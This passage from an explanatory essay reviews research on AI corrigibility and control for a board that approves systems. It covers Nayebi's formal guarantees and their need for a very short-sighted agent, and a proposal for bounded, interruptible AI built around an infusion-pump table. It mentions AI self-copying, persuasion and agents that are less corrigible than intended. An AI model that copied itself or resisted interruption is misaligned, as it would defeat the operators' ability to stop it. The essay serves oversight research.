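where B is the sum of the five weights, with the last multiplied by the largest possible task score. The margin for irreversible effects is always smaller than the fourth weight. The fourth weight is less than a quarter of B, because the three before it are larger. So γ / (1 − γ) has to be below 1/8, which means that γ has to be below 1/9. Such an agent would barely plan ahead. At γ = 0.1, the theorem's upper limit on the chance of failure also grows roughly tenfold with each extra round.

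A commenter on Nayebi's summary, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, raised a similar concern that strict priorities would work only in a very short-sighted agent. Nayebi replied that the safety scores measure only the current step, so the agent has no reason to trade them off against future outcomes. The commenter accepted this as a description of the mathematics but doubted that anyone could train a real AI to be short-sighted in the right way, and the condition on γ supports that doubt.

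Trained models also differ greatly from the agent in the proof, which maximises known scores almost perfectly. Nayebi suggests substitutes that developers could measure, such as the probability that a language model produces a stop signal. He says the measures for honesty and irreversible effects work for chats of about 4,000 tokens, but that tasks lasting several hours will need better data. Whether the method is practical for language models of the current scale is still an open question.

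He calls his framework the first implementable one of its kind. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) had already claimed to construct agents that met all five criteria and a sixth. It also described an agent that provably met every criterion but was still less corrigible than people would want. A board should therefore treat proofs of this kind as design ideas. The hospital would still need a stop button that works whatever the model's objective.

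### AI that is both bounded and interruptible

Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, proposes that developers build AI that is very capable in one domain and too weak elsewhere to cause a catastrophe. An AI laboratory assistant, for example, would need to understand chemistry and be able to design experiments, but it should not be good at persuading people or know enough about computers to copy itself to another machine. If developers aren't sure that a system is weak enough, they must also be able to interrupt it before its effects become unacceptable.

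The proposal would have developers describe how bounded and how interruptible a system's effects are, both inside and outside its domain. For the pump, the description might read:

| Effects | How bounded | How interruptible |
|---|---|---|
| On the patient's treatment | At most 100 units in any 24 hours | The motor can return to the default rate at once, but nobody can remove a dose already given |
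| On anything else | The model can send only a number to one pump | Staff can disconnect the model's computer |

The proposal depends on the conjecture that AI can deliver most of the benefits of superintelligence without the abilities that make it dangerous. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a valuable system with a narrow domain. The evidence about general models is weaker. In early 2025, Mateusz pointed out that a model which answered doctoral-level questions couldn't play noughts and crosses well, and took this as a sign that abilities can develop separately. He acknowledged that such gaps might not last. An incidental gap is a poor basis for approval because the model's next version may close it.

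A commenter objected that even a successful bounded system wouldn't stop someone else from building an unbounded one. This is a serious problem for the proposal as an industry-wide plan, but it matters less to a board judging one system. Mateusz excludes domains that people understand too poorly to set limits, including the automation of AI safety research as a whole. A board could apply the same test and refuse a system if its developer can't fill in all four cells of the table.
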